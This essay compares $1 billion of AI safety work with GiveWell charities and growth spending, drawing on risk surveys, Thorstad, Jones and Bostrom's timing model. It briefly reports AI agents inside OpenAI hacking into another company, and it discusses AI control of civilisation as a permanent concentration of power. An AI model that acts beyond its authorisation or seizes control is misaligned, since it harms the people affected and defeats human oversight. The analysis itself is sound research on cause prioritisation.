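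Daniel's selection argument also counts against Beckstead's comparison. Hospitals in rich countries choose treatments to help their patients, not to speed up innovation, and many of the people they save have already retired. Someone who cared only about speeding up innovation would pay for research directly, and would have no more reason to give to a hospital in Boston than to a bednet charity in Malawi. And if faster innovation brings humanity's end closer, the larger ripple effects of saving a life in a rich country could be a reason against Beckstead's conclusion.

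## How much risk does AI safety work remove, and does the reduction last?

Poverty programmes are probably a weak way to speed up long-run growth. Daniel's comparison also includes AI safety, as a good example of lowering the risk that growth stops. How good an example it is depends on the probability of an AI catastrophe, the share of that probability that extra work removes, and how long the benefit lasts. If the probability is 10 percent and a project removes 1 percent of it, the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points. The value of that reduction depends on the dangers humanity faces afterwards.

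### How likely is an AI catastrophe?

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent for the 2023 round.

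The median could double while the mean hardly moved because the new median depends on a narrow majority. Across three versions of the 2024 question, 51 percent of respondents gave a figure of 10 percent or more. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 people invited replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In the same survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave even odds of every occupation being automated only by 2098.

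Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's 2023 round. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* replied to critics that people underrated the method because of misunderstandings. But even if the sample were perfect, the AI researchers in it would be guessing about an event with no precedent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of its expert panel, LEAP. The survey asked for the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent if AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Most catastrophes of that size would leave billions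 of survivors, so the chance of extinction should be lower. But unlike LEAP, AI Impacts also counts a permanent loss of human power in which few people die.

Combining the 2 and 10 percent into one estimate would require the probability of each scenario, which LEAP does not provide. Its nearest figure is a forecast of the panel's opinions. According to a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expects 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. The institute had presented this figure as the probability of the rapid scenario, and corrected its report after a reader pointed out the error.

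Some people who work on AI safety give higher figures, or expect the danger sooner. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at over 10 percent. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who thinks the chance of extinction is at least 10 percent and calls that "ridiculously high". These are informed opinions, but people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to choose such jobs. Selection can have a large effect. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was about 50 percent before anyone had spoken.

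### How much of the risk can money remove?

The estimates above run from 2 percent to about 18, leaving aside the Harvard audience. Estimates of what money can do vary far more.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill start with a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, well below the 1 to 10 percent they attribute to experts. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 percent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, which lowers the risk by at least 0.001 percentage points. They acknowledge having "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates. An earlier draft, quoted in the critical blog post *Against longtermism*, asked readers to suppose that $1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001 percent. The later version gets the same figure by multiplying two numbers, both of which are judgements.

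Greaves and MacAskill's other examples rest on more evidence and show much smaller effects. Finding the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres wide would cost at most $1.2 billion, and the chance that one will hit the Earth in the next century is about one in 150 million. They assume that an impact would have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and that advance warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. The search would therefore reduce extinction risk by about three parts in a trillion per $1 billion spent. For pandemics, they use an extinction risk of about one in 22,000 over the century and an estimate that spending $250 billion on health systems would remove 1 percent of it, or about two parts in a billion per $1 billion. The AI figure is one part in 100,000 per $1 billion, more than 5,000 times the pandemic figure and over three million times the asteroid one.

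So the intervention with the weakest evidence looks by far the best. One good reason for this is that AI is probably more dangerous than asteroids and few people were working on it. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focusing on the problem. It spent under $30 million a year on it, so $1 billion would have covered over 30 years of that spending. But the AI estimate could be a thousand times too high, and nobody could detect the mistake from existing data.

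Other estimates have the same weakness. Mourrat's existential intervention removes 0.1 percentage points for roughly $80 billion, or 0.00125 points per $1 billion. This is close to Greaves and MacAskill's figure, but he chose it for illustration, so the agreement doesn't support either figure. The suggestion under his post that $3 billion might remove a percentage point implies an effect per dollar over 300 times as large as Greaves and MacAskill's. A forum post, *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, assumes that $25 billion would remove 1 percent of the risk from engineered and natural pandemics. It assumes the same rate for nuclear war because its author knew of no estimate.

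Events in 2025 and 2026 provide some evidence on whether safety methods work, though none of it measures how much extinction risk they remove. The Los Angeles Times reports that in the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. A leading developer had failed to control its own systems, so there is clearly some risk left to remove. But a donor can't tell from this failure whether another $1 billion would fix the problem or be wasted on methods that don't work.

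Experts expect precautions to help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk from AI. If the world carried on as usual, they thought 18 of these had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With practical precautions, the number fell to five. These figures are judgements, and a risk that fell only from 11 to 9 percent would drop out of the count. A catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Dangerous capabilities, which are closer to what worries AI safety researchers, were among the five risks that stayed above 10 percent.

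AI safety work includes policy, and governments have begun to act. On 12 June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The median LEAP expert gives a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict a model's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. Some of the panel expect smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. If they are right, part of the risk will disappear without donors' help, leaving less for their money to remove. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* argues that governments following ordinary cost-benefit rules would reduce existential risk almost as much as strongly longtermist governments would. Donors would have less to do once governments had acted, but persuading governments to act could be an excellent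 use of donors' money now.

Safety work can also do harm by making advanced AI arrive sooner. Research that makes a system follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, and useful products attract investment. Greaves and MacAskill's examples of safety research in 2021 included work inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which were also building more capable systems. One commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* thought it unclear whether past AI safety efforts, apart from building the field, had done more good than harm.

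A small acceleration in AI progress could cancel the benefit of safety work. LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. If each extra year of preparation cut the risk by 10 percent, the rate used in the forum extension of Jones's model, then bringing advanced AI forward by about five weeks would cancel the benefit of a project that removes 1 percent of the risk.

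### What if every century is this dangerous?

Greaves and MacAskill expect the benefits of preventing extinction to last because extinction and survival are both "persistent states", meaning that a world which enters either one tends to stay in it for a very long time. Unlike extinction, though, survival is persistent only if later dangers are small. They cite an estimate that humanity can expect at least another 87,000 years if it faces only natural risks, but people may create far greater dangers for themselves.

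Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows what follows if they do. Suppose each century of human existence has the same value, v, and each brings the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century's risk, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20 percent, the whole future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

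Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survivors have the value of this century, v, and then face the same future as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, so the gain is:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. A 20 percent risk leaves ten times as much to remove as a 2 percent risk, but survivors can expect only a tenth as much future. Halving the risk for this century is therefore worth half a century in either case, and eliminating it is worth one century.

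If a project removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, it is worth less when the risk is higher. Removing 0.1 points is worth half a century of life for all of humanity when the risk is 0.2 percent, but only half a year when it is 20 percent. At 20 percent, Greaves and MacAskill's 0.001 points would be worth about two days, which is a large benefit for $1 billion but not an astronomical one.

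A project that reduces risk for longer is worth more, though the gain is smaller than one might expect. Cutting the risk in every future century by a tenth, from 20 percent to 18 percent, would be worth five-ninths of a century. Even cutting it by nine-tenths, to 2 percent, would be worth only 45 centuries. Thorstad doubts that anything we do today could affect risks so far ahead.

Growth in the value of each century makes more difference. When the risk is 20 percent, a project that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth half as much as the present century if value grows in a straight line, so that the tenth century from now is ten times as good as this one. The project is worth 4.5 times the present century if value grows with the square of time, and 60 times if it grows with the cube. At a risk of 0.2 percent, cubic growth would make the project worth about 75 million times the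 present century. These figures assume that growth starts immediately, but cubic growth may have to wait until people settle other star systems.

Exponential growth can remove the limit. With a 20 percent risk each century, the expected value of the future is infinite if value grows by more than about 0.22 percent a year forever. Alice's 3 percent exceeds that, so Thorstad's result doesn't apply to her view unless the future has a definite end or growth eventually slows. Thorstad thinks indefinite exponential growth is implausible, for reasons much like Bob's.

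Constant danger also changes Bob's choice between safety and growth. Suppose the plateau arrives soon, but every century brings a 10 percent risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect about 1,000 more years, not 100 billion. Cutting this century's risk to 9.9 percent is worth one year on the plateau, and a four-month head start is worth about four months. The existential intervention is then about three times better, rather than 330 million times as Bob had thought. With the nine-hour head start that Ord's rough cost estimate implies, it is still about 1,000 times better. A short future makes both options less valuable, so Thorstad's argument strengthens the case for programmes that benefit people now more than the case for growth.

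### Will the danger pass?

Thorstad's result doesn't apply to *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority* because Mourrat assumes there is no extinction risk after the first 100 years. This is an extreme version of the time of perils hypothesis. The same cut in risk from 10 to 9.9 percent is worth one year if the danger recurs every century, and 100 million years if it never does.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, including this one, and the future after it is worth V_safe. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk then gains approximately:

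f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × V_safe

The extra term, (1 − r)^(N − 1), is the chance of surviving the rest of the dangerous period. (The full formula adds the benefit during the dangerous period, which is at most f × v.) V_safe is large only if the later risk is very low. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries, for a project that removes a tenth of a 20 percent risk this century.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
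|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, spending heavily to survive it makes sense. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

The main reason to doubt that the danger will pass soon is that it comes from powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Those who believe in a time of perils need to explain why safety will catch up with technology. The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to control its inventions, and Ord compares humanity to a young person who has yet to acquire virtues such as patience and unity.

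Thorstad finds the appeal to unity too vague to justify expecting a huge fall in risk. He argues that if a country with 5 percent of the world's people came to care about everyone, it would be trying to protect only twenty times as many people, so its concern about existential risk should rise no more than twentyfold. This probably underestimates the effect of unity, because a united world would also have less reason to build weapons or race to develop AI. Ending those rivalries could lower the risk by more than a change in how much each country cares.

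Growing wealth might also lead people to buy more safety, as in Aschenbrenner's model. Thorstad replies that safety technology can be dangerous. For example, technology that can deflect large asteroids away from the Earth could also be used to send one towards it, and Ord thinks this is a greater danger than a natural impact.

Settling other planets would protect humanity from disasters that strike only one planet. But Ord puts the natural risk this century at about one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six, so removing all natural risk would hardly change the total. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could probably follow people to Mars. Settlements light-years apart would be safer, because they might have years of warning, but Thorstad doesn't expect them for many millennia.

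For AI safety, the most important possibility is that advanced AI will end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single system that can manage every other risk. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but doesn't answer it. Greaves and MacAskill explain that such control could last because an AI ruler could watch every part of society, copy itself, and never die of old age. They raise this as a danger, since a dictator could use such a system to preserve an ideology for ever, but a well-designed AI could protect people for just as long. People would then have to accept an extraordinary concentration of power, and a mistake in the design could be permanent.

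Reducing AI risk now is vastly valuable only if the other risks to humanity also fall close to zero. In the rapid scenario, LEAP's median expert puts the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 15 percent from all causes and 10 percent from AI. For illustration, we can treat these as risks of extinction. If the AI risk disappears after this century but the other 5 percent recurs every century, removing 0.1 percentage points of AI risk now adds two years to humanity's expected survival. If the whole 15 percent recurs, it adds eight months.

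Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon, but he doesn't show that it won't. Even a small chance of a safe future lasting millions of years could account for most of the expected value of AI safety work, so how valuable the work is depends heavily on how one should treat small chances of enormous benefits.

### What $1 billion might remove

The last table combines the estimates. The low row uses LEAP's 2 percent chance of catastrophe and assumes that spending reduces AI risk at the rate in Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic example, 1 percent for $250 billion. The middle row uses AI Impacts' median of 10 percent and the forum post's rate for pandemics, 1 percent for $25 billion. The high row uses AI Impacts' mean of 18 percent and Greaves and MacAskill's rate for AI, 1 percent for $1 billion, which they consider a minimum. From the low row to the high row, the probability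 of catastrophe rises by a factor of 9 and the share of risk removed per dollar by a factor of 250.

The last two columns convert the reduction in risk into extra time for humanity. One assumes a total risk of 20 percent every century, and the other assumes that if humanity survives this century, it will have a million safe years. Estimates of the head start from $1 billion of growth spending ranged from zero to 25 hours. Safety spending gains more than 25 hours in every case except the low case with constant risk, where it gains three and a half hours. The table leaves out the possibility that safety work backfires and increases the risk.

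| Assumptions | Chance of AI catastrophe | Share removed by $1 billion | Risk removed, in percentage points | Time gained if danger is constant | Time gained if danger ends this century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2% | 0.004% | 0.00008 | 3.5 hours | 10 months |
| Middle | 10% | 0.04% | 0.004 | 1 week | 40 years |
| High | 18% | 1% | 0.18 | 11 months | 1,800 years |

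## What if only people alive today count?

Most of that extra time would go to people who don't exist yet. On the present-people view, they don't count, so the length of the future doesn't affect the comparison.

Bostrom considered this view in the last part of *Astronomical Waste*. He estimated that sudden extinction would cut short the lives of the six billion or so people then alive by about 40 years each, on average. He put that loss "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. Someone who held the view should treat extinction risk as very important but not overriding, and should choose a cause by working out where they could contribute most. Bostrom didn't attempt that calculation, but a rough one is now possible.

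### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell (2021, revised November 2025) puts the cost per life saved at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their babies, and $5,500 for bednets. Each figure is a weighted average over grants from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500.

Malaria medicine costs a few dollars per child, but most of the children who take it would have survived without it. GiveWell (2024) uses a grant in Nigeria to show how $3,000 saves one life. The money buys 2,189 monthly courses at $1.37 each, enough to cover 498 children under five for a malaria season. Without the medicine, malaria would kill about 4.1 of these children and their older neighbours in a year, 2.9 of them during the season. Studies suggest that the medicine prevents 46 percent of the deaths during the season, or 1.3. GiveWell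 lowers this to 1.0 because it expects the donation to lead other funders to move some of their money elsewhere.

### How much risk would $1 billion have to remove?

If global poverty charities can save a life for about $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance that everyone dies by 0.0024 percentage points also saves about 200,000 lives in expectation. If $1 billion of AI safety work lowers that chance by more, it saves more people in expectation than the charities do.

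Counting years of life instead of lives raises the break-even, because the charities in GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* mostly protect children under five. *Long-lasting insecticide treated nets*, a forum post, credits each child saved with about 80 years, while extinction would take about 40 from the average person. Those figures double the break-even to 0.0049 points. Eighty years is probably too many for a child in northern Nigeria, and using 60 would put the break-even at 0.0037. The same post notes that discounting future years at 3 percent reduces 80 years to about 30. The same discount reduces 40 years to about 23, which puts the break-even at 0.0032.

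The table applies these figures to the low, middle and high estimates of how much risk $1 billion of safety work might remove, and to Greaves and MacAskill's estimate. It assumes the catastrophe kills everyone and happens soon.

| Estimate | Risk removed, in percentage points | Expected lives saved | Value relative to the charities, by lives | Value relative to the charities, by years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
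| Low | 0.00008 | 6,600 | 1/30 | 1/60 |
| Greaves and MacAskill | 0.001 | 82,000 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.004 | 330,000 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| High | 0.18 | 15 million | 74 | 37 |

Both assumptions make AI safety look more valuable. The middle and high estimates come from a survey question that also covered a permanent loss of human power, which many people might survive. If a catastrophe came 20 years from now, someone with 40 years left to live would lose only 20 of them, which doubles the break-even point measured in years of life.

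Other considerations strengthen the case for AI safety. On this view, preventing a disaster that would kill 800 million people is worth a tenth as much as preventing extinction, so averting disasters that humanity would survive adds substantially to the value of safety work. The charities might also save fewer lives per dollar with another $1 billion than with their current funds. GiveWell directed about $1.45 billion to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024, and estimates that this will save 340,000 lives. It expects the cost of saving a life to rise as it funds the best opportunities. At $10,000 per life, the break-even in lives would fall to 0.0012 points, close to Greaves and MacAskill's figure.

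Counting lives also leaves out some of the good the charities do. GiveWell estimates that higher adult earnings make up 20 to 35 percent of the benefits it models for malaria medicine in Nigeria. Including those earnings would raise the break-even for that programme by about a quarter to a half.

### What a rich country should pay

Charles Jones, the economist whose earlier model weighed AI-driven growth against extinction, begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year if the money removed the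 whole risk.

His model makes the effect of the money explicit. People spend some of their income on safety for ten years, and then face a single chance of extinction:

risk = (1 − φ) × δ + φ × δ × e^(−αx)

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, x is spending, and α measures how well the spending works. Jones sets δ at 1 percent and φ at one half, and chooses α so that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

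Since all these inputs are uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations, but zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or too hard to reduce.

None of these figures counts future generations. When Jones adds one future generation, the same size as today's population and with twice as much life ahead of each person, the baseline budget nearly doubles, from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. Counting one more generation is still far from the total view.

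The spending percentages in Jones's model look too high given his own value of life, at least in the March 2025 version. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person, but lowering the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. This seems to be because the model counts ten years of lower consumption as if it lasted one year. If it counted the full cost, the first dollar of safety spending in his baseline would buy about 40 cents of benefit, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. His simpler calculation of the value of removing a 1 percent risk doesn't have this problem.

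The corrected baseline isn't a good reason to refuse safety work, though, because Jones was deliberately cautious about how much risk spending can remove. If spending a year of American GDP, about $29 trillion, removes only a quarter of a percentage point of risk, the first $1 billion removes about 0.000012 points. Even the low estimate in the table is almost seven times that.

At $10 million a life, spending $1 billion is worthwhile if it saves 100 Americans, which requires reducing the risk by 0.00003 percentage points. The low estimate meets that threshold, but a donor who could fund GiveWell's charities instead would need a reduction about 80 times as large. So the US government could be spending far too little on AI safety even if bednets are a better use of the next donation.

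Jones also cites a 2020 paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, which found that society would give up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid Covid-19, assuming a death rate of 0.44 percent. Like his figures for AI, this figure is a comparison with ordinary consumption in a rich country, where spending another $5,000 rarely saves a life.

### Why present people might want AI sooner

Bostrom allowed an exception to his 2003 comparison with poverty. If some people alive today have even a 1 percent chance of living long enough to enjoy an advanced civilisation's resources, extinction could deprive them of far more than 40 years of life. He doubted that extra wealth alone would do much for them, since Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But more years of healthy life and greater mental powers might not have the same diminishing returns.

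The exception probably makes little difference to the comparison with bednets. If advanced AI gave everyone an extra thousand years, a child saved from malaria this year would probably live to receive them too. Saving a life through either AI safety or bednets would then preserve more years, so the break-even would return to roughly 0.0024 points. It would fall much lower only if the life-extending treatments reached most of the world but not the children whom GiveWell's charities save.

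A longer life does change how speed compares with safety. Bostrom accepted enormous delays for small reductions in risk on the total view, but he thought the present-people view required weighing the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever:

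(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

The 97 percent also depends on valuing the thousandth year as much as the next one. With a 3 percent discount rate, the limit falls to about 44 percent. Bostrom also tries a function in which extra years gradually lose value, using a typical figure from health economics. This makes 1,400 years of life worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. Like the estimates of how people value income, that figure comes from choices about ordinary lives and may be a poor guide to lives lasting centuries.

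### How long should people wait?

Launching now or never isn't the real choice, because safety research could lower the risk while people wait. Let p be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The wait that maximises life expectancy in Bostrom's basic model is:

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

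If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. The table works out some cases.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait if the risk starts at 10% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | None | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1 year | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research is neither very slow nor very fast. If research is very slow, waiting is useless, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

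If a 10 percent risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year would raise the chance of a safe launch by one percentage point. But the model assumes that 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, so waiting loses more lives than it saves.

Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year is too high for the near future. He puts deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76 percent of the population. The 2.5 percent is right on average over a lifetime, but much of the world is young and most deaths will come later. With the actual rate in the formula, the best wait in this case is nearly five years instead of none. A two-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from 10 percent to about 8.8 percent, rather than the 5.5 percent or so required at Bostrom's rate. Cutting the risk by a tenth each year would justify that delay only at the actual rate.

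Bostrom's more detailed models let the rate of progress vary. He expects researchers to learn fastest once they have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until it exists, then pausing for months or a few years before full use. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban.

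On this view, if superintelligence would end most deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by 28 hours without making it safer would lead to as many deaths as $1 billion spent by GiveWell's charities would prevent. AI safety work could therefore do more harm than good for people alive today if it mainly slowed AI down.

Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off would then favour an earlier launch. But his model assumes that the benefits reach everyone. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, although protecting a child for a season costs about $7. Poor people therefore have good reason to doubt that they would be among the first to get treatments for ageing.

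### Objections to counting only years of life

Bostrom doesn't endorse this as a complete view. In a note on the forum version of the paper, he stresses that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. Critics thought readers would remember the conclusion and forget the caveat.

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people care about more than their own healthy years. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting while concern for parents favours hurrying, and that a moral theory can be worth studying as one part of a more complicated view. His reply about families is reasonable, but it doesn't address the desire people alive today can have for humanity to continue.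 Extinction would frustrate that desire, so even a view that counts only present people can give the future some weight.

Another commenter thought the choice of moral framework settled the answer in advance, and compared the framework to the outlook of a sociopath willing to kill for personal gain. The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom's calculation gives equal weight to everyone alive. Disturbingly, though, his rule would approve a launch certain to kill 96 percent of humanity if the remaining 4 percent could then expect to live 1,400 years. This follows from his observation that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die.

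Haggstrom adds in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom never mentions consent, though nobody could opt out of the launch of superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence.

Commenters also pointed to outcomes that the basic model omits. A failed launch might leave people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Medical research might lengthen lives without superintelligence, which would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom accepted that progress in longevity medicine would favour a later launch, but noted that it had been slow so far.

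### Which claims survive?

On the present-people view, AI safety work is more valuable than GiveWell's charities if $1 billion reduces the risk that everyone soon dies by at least 0.0024 percentage points, or about 0.005 points if we count years of life. The middle estimate falls between these two figures. Greaves and MacAskill argue for the overwhelming importance of the far future, but the estimate they use in that argument is below both figures, so it would make AI safety less valuable than the charities on this view.

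For AI safety to be vastly more valuable, say 1,000 times as good as the charities, $1 billion would have to remove 2.4 percentage points of risk, almost a quarter of a 10 percent risk. The most optimistic suggestion in the discussion of Mourrat's post, a reduction of one percentage point for $3 billion, would make AI safety about 140 times as good. Nobody could call the preference virtually infinite, because both options save people who are alive now, and the better one is whichever saves more.

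## How should one choose when unsure which model is right?

Alice and Bob each act as if their own view of the future were certain. Clara, the third character in *Assumptions about the far future and cause priority*, gives the exponential view and the plateau view a 50 percent chance each and chooses the intervention with the higher expected value.

One might expect her to be torn, but she sides with Bob, because one extremely good future can settle an expected-value comparison almost by itself. Let V_A be the value of the future if humanity survives and Alice is right, and V_B its value if Bob is right. The growth intervention adds 1 percent to Alice's future and almost nothing to Bob's. The existential intervention adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of reaching either. Clara's expected gains are:

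growth: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.01 × V_A = 0.0045 × V_A

lower risk: 0.5 × 0.001 × (V_A + V_B) = 0.0005 × (V_A + V_B)

Growth is better unless Bob's future is more than eight times as valuable as Alice's. Clara thinks it is, because she expects Bob's early acceleration to raise value to a plateau that Alice's steady growth never comes close to.

### Why the most optimistic model wins

Mourrat calls this reasoning "very fragile". Suppose Alice stops predicting a steady rate and claims only that growth will never fall below 3 percent a year. This claim is weaker, so Clara should find it at least as likely. But Alice can now agree with Bob's predictions until his growth rate drops below 3 percent, and disagree only from then on. Her future is then better than his, whatever he predicts, so Clara has to switch to growth.

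Even if Clara thinks Alice is probably wrong, Alice's view would still decide the matter unless Clara gave it a probability with more than a billion zeros after the decimal point. This is because, starting from Bob's plateau, 3 percent growth for the rest of the 100 billion years multiplies value by a number with more than a billion digits. Someone else could then outweigh Alice by predicting 4 percent growth. Mourrat concludes that Clara's method roughly amounts to choosing the most optimistic model available.

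Clara could instead average the percentage gains, which treats the two futures as equally valuable. Growth then adds 0.5 percent on average and lower risk adds 0.11 percent, so she would choose growth as long as she gave Alice's view more than an 11 percent chance of being right. Under this rule, a model can't dominate the choice just by assuming a more valuable future, but it's hard to see why a vast future should count for no more than a modest one.

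Clara may not need to settle this. Ord's rough cost estimate implies a nine-hour head start. With that head start, even Alice gains only 0.003 percent from growth, so she too would choose lower risk.

A commenter on the post suggested a different Clara, who is unsure what AI will do. In one of her scenarios, AI makes growth much faster, which makes the future both more valuable and more endangered. In the other, growth continues at about 2 percent, humanity stays in control, and the future is worth less. Suppose she gives the first scenario only a 10 percent chance but thinks its future would be 100 times as valuable. That scenario then accounts for 92 percent of the expected value, so she favours AI safety work even though she expects AI to be undramatic. The first Clara was misled in the same way, but here the numbers are modest enough that evidence could change the answer.

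### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a way of choosing fanatical if it would give up any certain benefit for a chance of a large enough one, however tiny the chance. Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives leads to "rounding error" conclusions in this way, because even a tiny chance of saving that many lives can outweigh a certain benefit.

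Fanaticism is hard to avoid, even though its name makes it sound like a mistake. A 99 percent chance of saving a billion people seems better than saving a million for certain. Reducing the chance by another 1 percent of its current value and multiplying the number of people by 1,000 again also seems an improvement, and so does every later step. After 2,062 steps, the chance of success is below one in a billion. If each gamble is better than the one before, the last must be better than saving a million people for certain. To reject that conclusion, one has to say either that "better than" doesn't carry over from step to step, or that at some step no number of people saved, however large, could make up for a slightly lower chance of success.

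Ignoring very small chances doesn't work well either. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion of AI safety spending lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. Their philanthropist, Shivani, has $10,000 to give, so her donation would lower it by one in 10 billion. If donors ignored every chance below one in a billion, 100,000 people in Shivani's position would each decide that their donation was pointless, even though together they would lower the risk by one in 100,000, which is well above the cutoff.

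On the other side, fanaticism makes evidence almost irrelevant. Suppose a stranger promises to save a trillion lives by magic if you hand over $10. If you doubt him, he can raise the number faster than you can lower the probability. This problem is known as Pascal's Mugging, and a fanatic has no principled way to refuse. GiveWell (2011) argued that relying only on rough expected values is a mistake, because it gives no preference to well-grounded estimates over shaky ones. The remedy it proposed was to adjust each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If bell curves describe both the true effects of charities and the errors in estimating them, and the average effect is zero, a simple version is:

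adjusted estimate = raw estimate × s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is how widely charities' true effects vary, and e is the typical error in the estimate. If s is 10, an estimate of 20 with an error of 10 becomes 10. An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of a million with an error of a million becomes 0.0001. If the error grows with the claim, raising the number makes the stranger's offer less attractive.

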